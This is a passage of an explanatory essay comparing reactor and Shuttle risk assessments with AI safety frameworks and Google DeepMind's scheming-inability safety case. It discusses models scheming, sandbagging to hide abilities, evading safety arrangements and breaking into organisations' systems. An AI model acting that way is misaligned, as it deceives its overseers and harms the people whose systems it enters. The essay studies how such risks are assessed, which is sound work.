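The first reader underestimates the total danger and the second overestimates it, but both think the list contains most of the danger when it contains a quarter of it. The errors partly cancel in the estimated total but reinforce each other in the list's estimated share. Both readers would therefore spend too much on blocking the listed routes. If a critic then showed that none of those routes could work, both would think only a 3% danger remained, when the true figure was 15%.

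Adding causes to a list, as Dubé-Rioux and Russo's managers did, helps people notice what they had left out, but it also gives random error more chances to make one entry look better than it is. In Smith and Winkler's example, going from five options to ten raises the average overestimate of the chosen option from 1.16 to 1.54 standard deviations. Extending a list to look for gaps is therefore a reason to be more sceptical of its most convincing entry.

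## Reactor and spacecraft risk assessments checked against accidents

The students and mechanics divided imaginary car breakdowns among the branches of a fault tree, and their answers were not checked against real ones. In the nuclear and space industries, experts listed the routes to a disaster, estimated the probability of each and then ran the machines for decades, so anyone can compare their lists with the accidents that followed.

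### How the Reactor Safety Study built its list

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the operators stop the nuclear reaction, so pumps must keep cooling it. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and may release radioactive material. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the American authorities used a poll of experts in 1957 to estimate the chance of a very severe accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. They admitted that nobody would ever know the exact number.

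Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replaced the poll with a calculation. He directed the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses American reactors. The study took three years, involved 60 people and cost about four million dollars.

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with one initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and splits each time a safety system either works or fails, so every path through it is a possible accident. The team estimated how often each safety system would fail by drawing a fault tree of causes, such as a stuck valve, a failed pump or a maintenance error, and taking the rate of each cause from records of similar equipment. In an invented example, a pipe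 bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, so that path melts the core once in 100,000 years.

The team screened thousands of paths in this way and added up the probabilities of those that led to a melted core. The total was about one melted core per 20,000 years of operation by one reactor, a figure that engineers now call the core-damage frequency. For 100 reactors, that meant a one in 200 chance of a melted core each year. The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

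The team accepted that it could not prove its list complete, but thought it unlikely that it had missed an accident that would significantly change the overall risk. It had a good argument for this, because a reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, and physicists know what makes fuel melt. The team could therefore work backwards from melting instead of trying to guess every possible mishap. This method covers the broad categories well, since the fuel must either lose its cooling or produce too much heat, but it is much less reliable for finding every particular way to lose the cooling.

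### The Lewis review

In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to examine the study. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method and recommended using it more widely. The group could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but was certain that its margin of error was too small.

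One calculation shows why they distrusted the numbers. The team wanted the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to enter the core. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail with a probability of 10^−12. If one failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three, the probability is 10^−6. The team had no evidence for choosing between these figures, so it multiplied them and took the square root:

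√(10^−12 × 10^−6) = 10^−9.

An ordinary average of the same two figures gives about 5 × 10^−7, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". A strategy list whose entries share an assumption presents the same difficulty, because in both cases the answer depends almost entirely on how often things fail together.

The reviewers wrote that nobody can construct a tree that is complete in the mathematical sense, so they asked whether the team had missed anything that would at least double the total risk. Nobody had found such an accident sequence since 1975, and some reviewers concluded that the missing sequences could raise the risk by a small multiple at most, not tenfold. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up." One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high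 confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone had established. The reviewers also rejected the team's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

They did find errors that overstated the risk. The team had left out operators' ability to improvise, although staff at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had improvised to keep a reactor cool in 1975 after a fire burned through the cables of its safety systems.

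The NRC responded in January 1979 with a policy statement (NRC, 1979) withdrawing any past endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part that most politicians and journalists had read. The NRC also agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened as designed, but then it stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

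Rasmussen's team had listed most of this in general terms. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the team had found equipment upsets, small coolant leaks and human error to be important contributors to the risk, and that the NRC had not given them enough priority. The accident combined all three. But the team's estimate of how often a reactor would go without emergency cooling water left out the possibility that poor instruments would lead the operators to turn the water down, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). OpenAI's published policies similarly included the broad category of the Hugging Face break-in but missed the particular route.

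In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling because they misread the water level. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and was not damaged. The incident was not recognized as a forerunner of an unlisted accident. A year later, Lewis and colleagues wrote that such forerunners might be expected to have appeared by then, and that any that had, except perhaps Browns Ferry, had gone unrecognized.

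### The estimate against the record

By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and three accidents had melted a core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The rate was therefore about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times what Rasmussen's team had calculated. Benjamin and colleagues note that the first two accidents happened within about the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of about one per 2,000, or ten times the calculated rate. They conclude that the true risk in 1975 was four to ten times the estimate.

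If the estimate of one per 20,000 reactor-years had been exactly right for every reactor, the chance of three or more such accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about 4%. Another 5,000 or so reactor-years have since passed without a meltdown, and including them raises that chance to about 8%. The record is therefore evidence, though not overwhelming, that the estimate was too low. A factor of four is also within the team's stated range of error.

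People also dispute which accidents belong in the comparison. The team studied American reactors cooled by ordinary water, and analysed only two plants in detail. Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. American plants alone had one meltdown in roughly 4,000 reactor-years by 2014. At an estimated rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would be about 18%. But three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five meltdowns worldwide, or one per 3,000 reactor-years.

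The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American electricity industry's research body, thought the estimate was probably much too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the figure could not be too low by a factor of four or more. The worldwide accident record up to 2014 was right at that limit, and the early record was well beyond it.

Benjamin and colleagues sort the accidents into listed and unlisted routes. They treat only Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power for cooling, as the result of a known risk. At Chernobyl, operators did things that the risk analyses of the time did not cover. One accident by a known route in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the original estimate, so that estimate may have been about right for the listed routes and wrong mainly because of the unlisted ones. But one accident is too few to estimate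 the rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,700 reactor-years to one in 590,000. Some experts also think that the industry had underrated the danger at Fukushima, as the Lewis reviewers' doubts about earthquakes suggest.

In its account of the period, the NRC writes that these early fault trees were good at uncovering unexpected weaknesses, but gave realistic odds only when engineers had enough data and enough imagination to think of the important accident sequences.

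### How the regulator treats what is missing

Completeness uncertainty is doubt about a risk estimate because the analysis may have left out some routes to an accident. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain to reactor owners and NRC staff how to handle it. PRAs are probabilistic risk assessments, the kind of analysis that Rasmussen's team pioneered. Drouin and colleagues distinguish completeness uncertainty from doubt about the numbers in a model, such as how often a pump fails, and from doubt about which model to use.

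Analysts may or may not know what a risk assessment leaves out. A reactor's owner may knowingly omit earthquakes, or accidents during shutdown, because the analysis would cost too much or because there is no accepted method. Other routes to an accident are missing because no one has recognised them.

For a known gap, the owner can either extend the analysis or use a bounding calculation, which assumes the worst about everything uncertain. Suppose, as an invented example, that a large aircraft hits a given plant once in ten million years. Even if every crash melted the core, crashes would add only one meltdown in ten million years, which is 1/500 of Rasmussen's total. This is an upper bound because it covers every such crash, whether or not anyone has imagined how it would damage the plant.

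Nobody can do this for a route that nobody has thought of, as Drouin and colleagues explicitly say. For unknown gaps, they rely on safety margins, meaning equipment stronger than the analysis requires, and on monitoring plants and correcting faults as they appear. These precautions don't depend on knowing the route, but they provide no figure for how much risk remains.

### What NASA believed about the Space Shuttle

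NASA has tried to supply such a figure from the Space Shuttle's record. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost its crew twice. In 1986, a seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets leaked hot gas, which ruptured the main fuel tank. In 2003, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch.

One early analysis put the chance of losing a Shuttle between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight, and another put it at 1 in 35. When the physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the Challenger accident, he heard estimates ranging from about 1 in 100, mostly from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers.

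Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, reassessed the whole programme using NASA's latest risk model, which included what engineers had learned from 30 years of flights. She estimated a 1 in 12 chance of losing the Shuttle on the first flight and found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, the last of which was Challenger's. If each estimate had applied to all 25 flights, the chance of losing at least one Shuttle would have been as follows.

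| Estimated risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (lowest early analysis) | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 (top of the same analysis) | 2.5% |
| 1 in 35 (another early analysis) | 52% |
| 1 in 12 (Hamlin's figure for the first flight) | 89% |

The lowest risk estimates fit the flight record very badly. But 1 in 12 may be too high, because at that rate the first 24 flights would all have returned safely only about 12% of the time. An estimate of 1 in 35 fits the flight record slightly better, though Hamlin's model also uses what engineers learned from damage on flights that came back.

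She found that risk fell in steps rather than gradually with each flight. It fell by about 40% after NASA redesigned the Shuttle following the Challenger accident, rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more pieces began to break off, and fell by about 35% after the Columbia accident. The switch from Freon was a small change in manufacturing, but it made an old list of dangers out of date.

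### The margin for unknown and underappreciated risk

In NASA-funded work, Allan Benjamin, Homayoon Dezfuli and Chris Everett estimated how much risk the analysts of the time would have missed even with a full assessment. They took Hamlin's model and removed what was learned from the two accidents. The real risk was about five times the risk left in the model before the Challenger flight, and about three times by the 87th flight.

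They call the difference "unknown and underappreciated" risk. Engineers had seen damaged seals and foam strikes on earlier flights, but NASA underappreciated both routes, judging them much less dangerous than they were. The difference is therefore larger than the risk from unlisted routes alone, because it also includes known routes whose estimated probability was far too low.

Unmanned rockets provided far more failures to study, since 390 of the world's 4,378 launches between 1957 and 1999 failed. For the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed in great haste, the total early risk was about ten times the known risk, and for the American Atlas it was about three times. The American Delta showed almost no hidden risk at first, because its designers had started from an older rocket, the Thor, whose weaknesses had already caused five failures in ten launches. In each programme the total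 risk halved after about 40 flights, as engineers removed causes of failure after discovering them.

From these histories they derived a margin to add to the calculated risk of a new system. If the known routes have a combined probability k and the margin is m, the total is

k × (1 + m).

The last column of the table applies this to a system whose known routes give a 1 in 500 chance of loss.

| Circumstances | Margin | Total risk |
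|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights or equivalent uses, with risk levelled off | 0 | 1 in 500 |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety first | About 1 | 1 in 250 |
| Moderate time pressure with cost ranked equal to safety, or new technology under heavy pressure with safety ranked first | About 2 | 1 in 167 |
| New technology, heavy time pressure, cost or schedule ranked at least equal to safety | About 4 | 1 in 100 |
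| New technology, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule ranked well above safety | Up to 9 | 1 in 50 |

A margin of 4 implies that 80% of the risk comes from routes the analysts missed or underrated. A designer who has promised a total risk of 1 in 500 must therefore get the known risk down to 1 in 2,500.

These are rough guidelines from a handful of programmes, and they do not always fit closely. The margin of 1 for a careful new system supposedly comes from Delta, whose own early record suggests a margin near zero. The margin also grows in proportion to the known risk, so an engineer can shrink it on paper by fixing known faults. Benjamin and colleagues defend this only where the fixes are general. For example, after the Columbia accident, astronauts began to photograph the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs would also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids.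 A repair that blocks only one exact sequence of events leaves the unknown risk unchanged.

### Estimating the remainder from a count

An analyst with a record of past incidents can estimate the unlisted remainder without comparing one industry with another. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If n is the number of incidents so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about

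f₁ / n.

If a past incident chosen at random had happened last, it would have been new only if no other incident on record was of the same kind. The proportion of incidents for which that is true is f₁ / n. If the order of the incidents carries no information, the probability that the next one will be new is therefore about f₁ / n.

Suppose a factory has recorded 40 incidents. Ten kinds have occurred once, five kinds twice and four kinds five times. The chance that the next incident will be a new kind is about 10 / 40, or 25%. With so few incidents the estimate is imprecise, and a standard formula for its error gives a range from about 5% to 45%.

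The result depends on how the analyst defines a kind of incident. If he describes each of the 40 incidents in enough detail, no two are alike, and the estimate is 100%. If he sorts them into "equipment failure" and "human error", both kinds have occurred many times, and the estimate is zero. The estimate is useful only if incidents of the same kind call for the same precaution. It also ignores severity, so a 25% chance of a new kind of incident could mean a minor fall or a fire that destroys the factory.

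Disasters are usually too rare to give reliable estimates. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima each happened in a different way, so the formula gives a 100% chance that the next meltdown will be of a new kind, but three events are too few to trust that number. Analysts can get more data from near misses, such as the one at Davis-Besse. The NRC has searched its records for near misses systematically since 1979, as the Lewis reviewers had urged.

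### Testing software with random inputs

Software testers have the large samples that reactor engineers lack. In fuzzing, a tester feeds a program millions of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme showed in 2018 that this resembles a biologist's search for unseen species, where each part of the program that an input reaches counts as a species.

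Suppose a tester has run ten million random inputs without a crash, and 20 parts of the program have each been reached by only one of them. The chance that the next input reaches a new part is about 20 / 10,000,000, or one in 500,000. If every input that causes a crash would also reach a new part, the chance of a crash on the next input can be no higher than that. The tester can therefore estimate an upper limit on the remaining risk without knowing what the undiscovered bugs are.

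That ceiling holds for inputs that keep coming from the same random source. The most popular fuzzers instead keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and make variations on it, so they get better at finding things as they go. In 2021 Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found that the usual estimates substantially understate these fuzzers' chance of a discovery. A tester who relied on the estimates might stop a test that would need to run many times longer to reach the intended level of safety. Böhme and his colleagues were able to devise corrections because they knew how the fuzzers adapt.

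### When someone chooses the route

The method assumes that the next event comes from the same source as the earlier ones. That assumption fails when an opponent chooses how to attack. If the factory's owners block every kind of incident on their list, any successful break-in must be of a new kind, whatever probability the 40 earlier incidents suggested. Similarly, an attacker who reads a program can find a bug that random inputs would hit once in a billion tries, and write the input that triggers it.

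Growing ability causes a different error, even without hostile intent. A route that needs a skill no agent has had yet cannot appear in the record, however long the record is. A thousand incidents caused by less capable agents could bring the estimate close to zero. That estimate would be right for those agents, but it would not cover a more capable one that could easily take routes they could not. The problem is milder for Böhme's fuzzers, because they improve by a procedure that their designers wrote and can analyse.

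NASA's margins and the reactor calculations both rest on the same assumption, that the hazard does not deliberately adapt to safety measures. This is true of the Shuttle's seals and foam. It is also true of two cooling pumps that each fail independently once in 1,000 attempts, so both fail together about once in a million. That figure does not apply to a saboteur, who would disable both on purpose, and Rasmussen's team did not estimate the probability of sabotage.

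## How AI safety frameworks and safety cases treat unlisted routes to harm

AI developers have no decades-long accident record to check their lists against, and a capable model might choose its own route to harm. Since 2024, twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangers the companies look for in their models and how they will respond to any they find. Lawmakers have started to rely on these documents.

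### What the rules require

In the European Union, a company whose general-purpose model could cause large-scale harm can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other risks, starting from broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights and using what they know about similar models, past incidents and near misses.

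The company then writes scenarios for each risk it has identified, and the Code lets the company decide how many scenarios it needs and how detailed they should be. These scenarios cover only identified risks, so the Code also requires open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour.

California requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that detailed commitments may therefore expose a company to legal liability. This gives companies a reason not to promise a search for unknown risks, because it is hard to prove that such a search was thorough enough.

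### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 100% means it is exemplary. The median overall score was 18%.

One criterion is open-ended red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave in order to find dangers that nobody has named. To score well, a company must commit to doing this before release, with both its own staff and outsiders, and explain why the testers have enough time, access and expertise. Nine companies scored 0% and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, suggest that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of these companies describes a process for finding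 such risks.

No company scored above 10% for using red-team findings to revise its account of how harm could happen. Scores on watching for new risks after release varied more.

| Company | Overall score | Identifying risks | Watching for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 10% |
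| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 5% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 25% |

These scores measure written promises. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper but got no credit for it because its framework contains no promise to continue the practice. The scores also predate the version of the framework Anthropic published in February 2026. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so that score warrants some caution.

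In an early version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI called its list of risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a dedicated workstream to find new ones. The later version that Stelling and colleagues scored instead gives tests that a risk must pass before OpenAI tracks it, including that it be plausible and measurable. Meta uses similar tests. These tests are sensible for dividing up staff time, but a danger that nobody has described cannot pass them.

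Cohere leaves out nuclear risks and self-copying AI partly because research on how likely they are often lacks "clear theoretical threat models". Immature research is weak evidence that a danger doesn't exist, by Dellsén's measure of how sensitive a search is.

### Structured searches for hazards

Safety engineers have developed methods of searching for hazards that depend less on what happens to come to mind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In hazard identification (HAZID), a group meets early in a project and works through the possible hazards, what could trigger each one, what would follow, and what safeguards exist.

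A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is more mechanical. The group combines each property of a system with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less", then asks what could cause each result and what would happen next. For cooling water in a reactor, the combinations include "no flow" and "less flow". For a machine used to test AI agents, "more internet access" leads the group to consider a connection that should not be there, which is what went wrong in Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

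System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw a diagram showing what controls each part of the system, what commands each controller can give and what information it receives. They then ask whether harm could follow if a command is not given, is given at the wrong moment, stops too soon or lasts too long. Rasmussen's team left out the combination that later occurred at Three Mile Island, where misleading instruments led operators to cut back emergency cooling. STPA would have directed the team to that combination, although this is much easier to see after the accident.

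Analysts using these methods search only the system they have described. A group studying Layzell's oscillator could have applied every guide word to its currents and voltages without considering the other computers in the room, because the circuit diagram did not include those computers. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers developed such methods for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. A general-purpose model has neither, and customers connect it to tools and products that its developer may never see.

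Analysts can also work backwards from a harm to its possible causes. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, cited by Ziosi and colleagues, consider this useful when much is uncertain but poorly suited to interactions such as competition between companies. They also recommend using published catalogues of AI risks to reduce blind spots, but warn that a catalogue can look more complete than it is, as the pruned fault tree for a car did to the students who saw it.

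### Open-ended red teaming

Red teamers don't need a diagram because they work with the model itself. They also produce better evidence than people who write lists, because they can demonstrate the problems they find. If they find nothing, the value of the search depends on how many of them looked, how skilled they were, and how much time and access they had. Stelling and colleagues ask companies to publish most of this information, but the frameworks don't include it.

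A company could also publish how many kinds of problem its testers had found exactly once. That would allow an estimate by Turing and Good's method, but only for problems that those testers could find in that model by the same means. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many harms appear only after other companies have built a model into their products. Testers who examine the model alone may have no chance of finding these harms.

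### Thresholds based on ability

A developer can measure what a model can do instead of predicting how it might cause harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must take extra precautions. For example, a model that can break into well-defended computer networks needs stronger safeguards whether its user wants to steal money, shut down a hospital or do something nobody has imagined. The threshold therefore covers unlisted routes as long as they rely on an ability the developer measures.

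Most frameworks measure abilities from a list that covers only two to four areas of risk, so a model that could cause harm in some other way might pass every test. Some thresholds also depend on named routes. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". Read literally, it would not apply to a model that enabled an attack nobody had described.

Ziosi and colleagues also object that capability is only a stand-in for risk. In American aviation, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. That limit covers failures from any cause, including unforeseen ones. A capability threshold isn't tied to a comparable figure, so nobody can calculate how much risk remains from routes outside the list.

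Several developers judge a model's risk partly by comparing it with other models. A danger that everyone has overlooked may be present in both models, in which case the comparison won't reveal it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can also build up unnoticed over successive comparisons. For example, if each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

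### Safety margins

A safety margin allows for measurement errors and for changes after a test. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the level of ability that would require extra precautions. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the higher level (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

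How large the gap must be depends on how quickly models improve. If an ability doubles every four months and the company tests every six months, the ability can grow between tests by a factor of

2^(6/4), or about 2.8.

The alert threshold would then have to be no higher than about 35% of the level it protects. The reviewers add that a company cannot assume these abilities will grow slowly, because developers are trying to improve some of them to make products more useful.

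The EU Code also requires a margin that allows for weak testing and later improvements. But AI developers have to guess how large to make it, whereas NASA's engineers could base their margins on decades of launches. A margin also helps only with abilities that somebody measures, so lowering the threshold for cyberattacks does nothing about an unrecognised ability in another field.

### Incident reports

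Incident reports can reveal a route to harm that nobody imagined. The EU Code therefore sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Anyone can also submit incidents to public collections such as the AI Incident Database. Ziosi and colleagues note that these collections rely mostly on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attracted attention over the most common or most harmful ones. Organisations also cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and some did not notice that Claude had broken into them.

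The greater limitation is that an incident has to happen first. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues warn that this may not work for AI if the first serious failure is worldwide or irreversible.

### Neglect or a missing method?

Stelling and colleagues argue that companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. A company that adopted the best commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For unknown risks, copying would help mainly after release, when other companies could watch for new dangers as Meta promises to. No company has made a good commitment to search for unknown risks before release, although researchers have published methods that companies could adopt.

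Ziosi and colleagues sort unsolved problems in AI risk management into three groups: experts disagree, established risk management doesn't fit AI well, or good methods exist but companies don't use them properly. They place the search for unknown risks and unprecedented events in the second group, which suggests that using existing methods more diligently would not be enough.

Both views can be right. A company could promise today to pay a set number of experts to search for a set number of weeks, and failing to do so is neglect. But no existing method would let it promise that the search would find most of the routes to harm that matter.

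### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

An imagined strategy gives a useful lower bound only if it would work, and people usually have to argue about whether it would. A successful capability test settles that question for the conditions in which it took place. If an agent breaks into a test server, it can break into that server. Let r₁ to r_k be the results of k attempts under the same conditions, and c the best result of which the system is capable. Then

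c ≥ max(r₁, …, r_k).

Further attempts can raise the lower bound but not reduce it. The Go program that repeatedly beat KataGo provided such a bound. Testers still have to check how a success came about, because the model may have seen the answer during training or the scoring may be faulty. A success against a test server also doesn't prove that the agent could break into a better-defended one.

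A failed test does not give an upper bound, because the best result in testing may be far below c. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will, and that small changes to the wording of a task can greatly alter the result.

For example, a model that succeeds at some dangerous task in 2% of attempts has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of failing all of 20 tests, and its developer would then probably conclude that it cannot do the task. If users later make 1,000 attempts, they can expect about 20 successes.

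More tests would correct this error, but they may not reveal sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A model that holds back once may do so every time. Suppose that a developer thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks an ability, and that weak testing would miss the ability 20% of the time. After a failed test, the chance that the model lacks it is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%.

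If a model with the ability also had a 30% chance of holding back, it would fail 44% of the time. A failure would then raise the chance that a model lacks the ability to only about 69%.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Showing that a system is safe is harder than showing that it is dangerous, because one workable route to harm is enough to prove danger, while a safety case has to cover every route. In effect, it needs an upper bound on what the system could do.

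In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its authors argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation.
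- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows without a list of the ways a model might scheme. Rasmussen's team used a similar shortcut when it reasoned backwards from melted fuel. The physics of reactor fuel strongly supported that reasoning, whereas Google DeepMind's first premise covers every possible scheme, including those nobody has thought of.

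Stephen Barrett, Francisco Javier Campos Zabala and their colleagues tested the premise by looking for counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases the company's normal checks let through one bad change, without any stealth involved.

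The CrowdStrike case is the better counter-example, because Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Google DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. Both cases were accidents, so they do not directly refute a claim about scheming. But they show that a single accepted change can do enormous damage, so a scheming model might need to make only one.

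The reviewers found little support for the premise in Google DeepMind's evidence. The company described part of it as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees. They thought the company's expert sources showed at most that awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees, not that the level Google DeepMind chose was the right minimum.

They also looked for other routes to harm before comparing their ideas with the company's. In one group, a current model weakens the company's safety arrangements, perhaps only because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model causes the harm. A safety case that examines one model at a time could easily miss this. The company's framework also separates misuse by people from misalignment, in which a model pursues the wrong goals, and so leaves out harm that combines the two.

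For the second premise, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the model lacked the two abilities than if it had them. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities it would need in real use. Google DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing to the best of its ability. The reviewers gave no numerical scores because several of the tests overlapped and any figures would have been highly subjective.

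### Defeaters and the doubt that remains

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a step in a safety case. Google DeepMind had published several defeaters to its own safety case and called them important, but said the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed that the company considered the remaining risk acceptable, but the company had not estimated that risk or explained why it was acceptable. They concluded that nobody could accept the risk while the defeaters were unresolved, and did not assess how much confidence the case deserved.

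The review used Assurance 2.0, a method that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. This is a demanding standard for the doubts people raise, but it cannot guarantee that they have raised all the important ones. The reviewers tried to reduce this problem by working separately before they met, so that the first ideas would not narrow everyone's thinking.

Their standard may also have been too strict for this document. They judged it as if the company had used it to decide whether to deploy the model, although they could not tell whether it was only a research exercise. They praised the company for publishing an argument clear enough for outsiders to examine.

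### Strategies with no human analogue

In a follow-up later in 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined whether a company using Google's model could rely on this safety case. They invented a company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its software.

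The team listed 18 defeaters to RobotCorp's safety case. One is that an AI may use strategies with no human analogue. Google DeepMind had compared its model with highly skilled people, which may understate the danger if the AI can cause harm in a way no person would. A related defeater is that an agent might try a huge number of configurations until one worked, without understanding its situation. Layzell's circuits evolved into radios in much this way.

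The team did not resolve the defeater about non-human strategies and called it structural for any argument that the agent is incapable of causing harm. Better tests on the same human scale would not remove it, and the team had no other scale to propose. The team considered the problem less serious for RobotCorp's case as a whole, because that case relied more on limiting damage than on the agent's lack of ability.

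This is a reasonable response, since a limit on damage can work against a strategy that nobody predicted. But RobotCorp's case also claims that its safeguards are sufficient together, which requires that no single cause can defeat them all. The team rated its doubt about this claim as high and left the doubt unresolved. The Reactor Safety Study had the same difficulty ruling out a single cause that could make its three control rods fail together.

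RobotCorp's safety case also claims that all the remaining risks have been identified. The team raised the defeater that employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they get used to the agent. It rated this doubt as high too, and noted that neither more evidence nor a better argument could remove it. The case also sets a numerical risk target of 1 in 10,000, but nobody had derived that number by calculation. If known routes accounted for half of the permitted risk, all the routes the team had not thought of could together account for no more than the other half.

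The team found some missing routes by comparing its safety case with British government guidance on harm caused by employees. It had not considered that the AI might influence staff or help a malicious person gain access to systems or data. A list written for another problem can reveal gaps, but only those that people in the other field already know about.

The team eventually had RobotCorp decide only whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence, not whether to deploy the agent. The team had no real evidence to assess, so the exercise shows how the method would work but not whether such an agent would be safe.

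Several of the critiques discussed here share contributors. Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on both the review and the RobotCorp study, and Bloomfield helped develop Assurance 2.0. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote the framework assessment, the survey of open problems and the review. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if four separate groups had reached the same conclusions.

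### A trial on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Barrett and colleagues also sketched how their method would apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They gave its main claim as the statement that if anyone builds a superintelligence with current techniques, it will cause a catastrophe for civilisation, and divided it into four parts:

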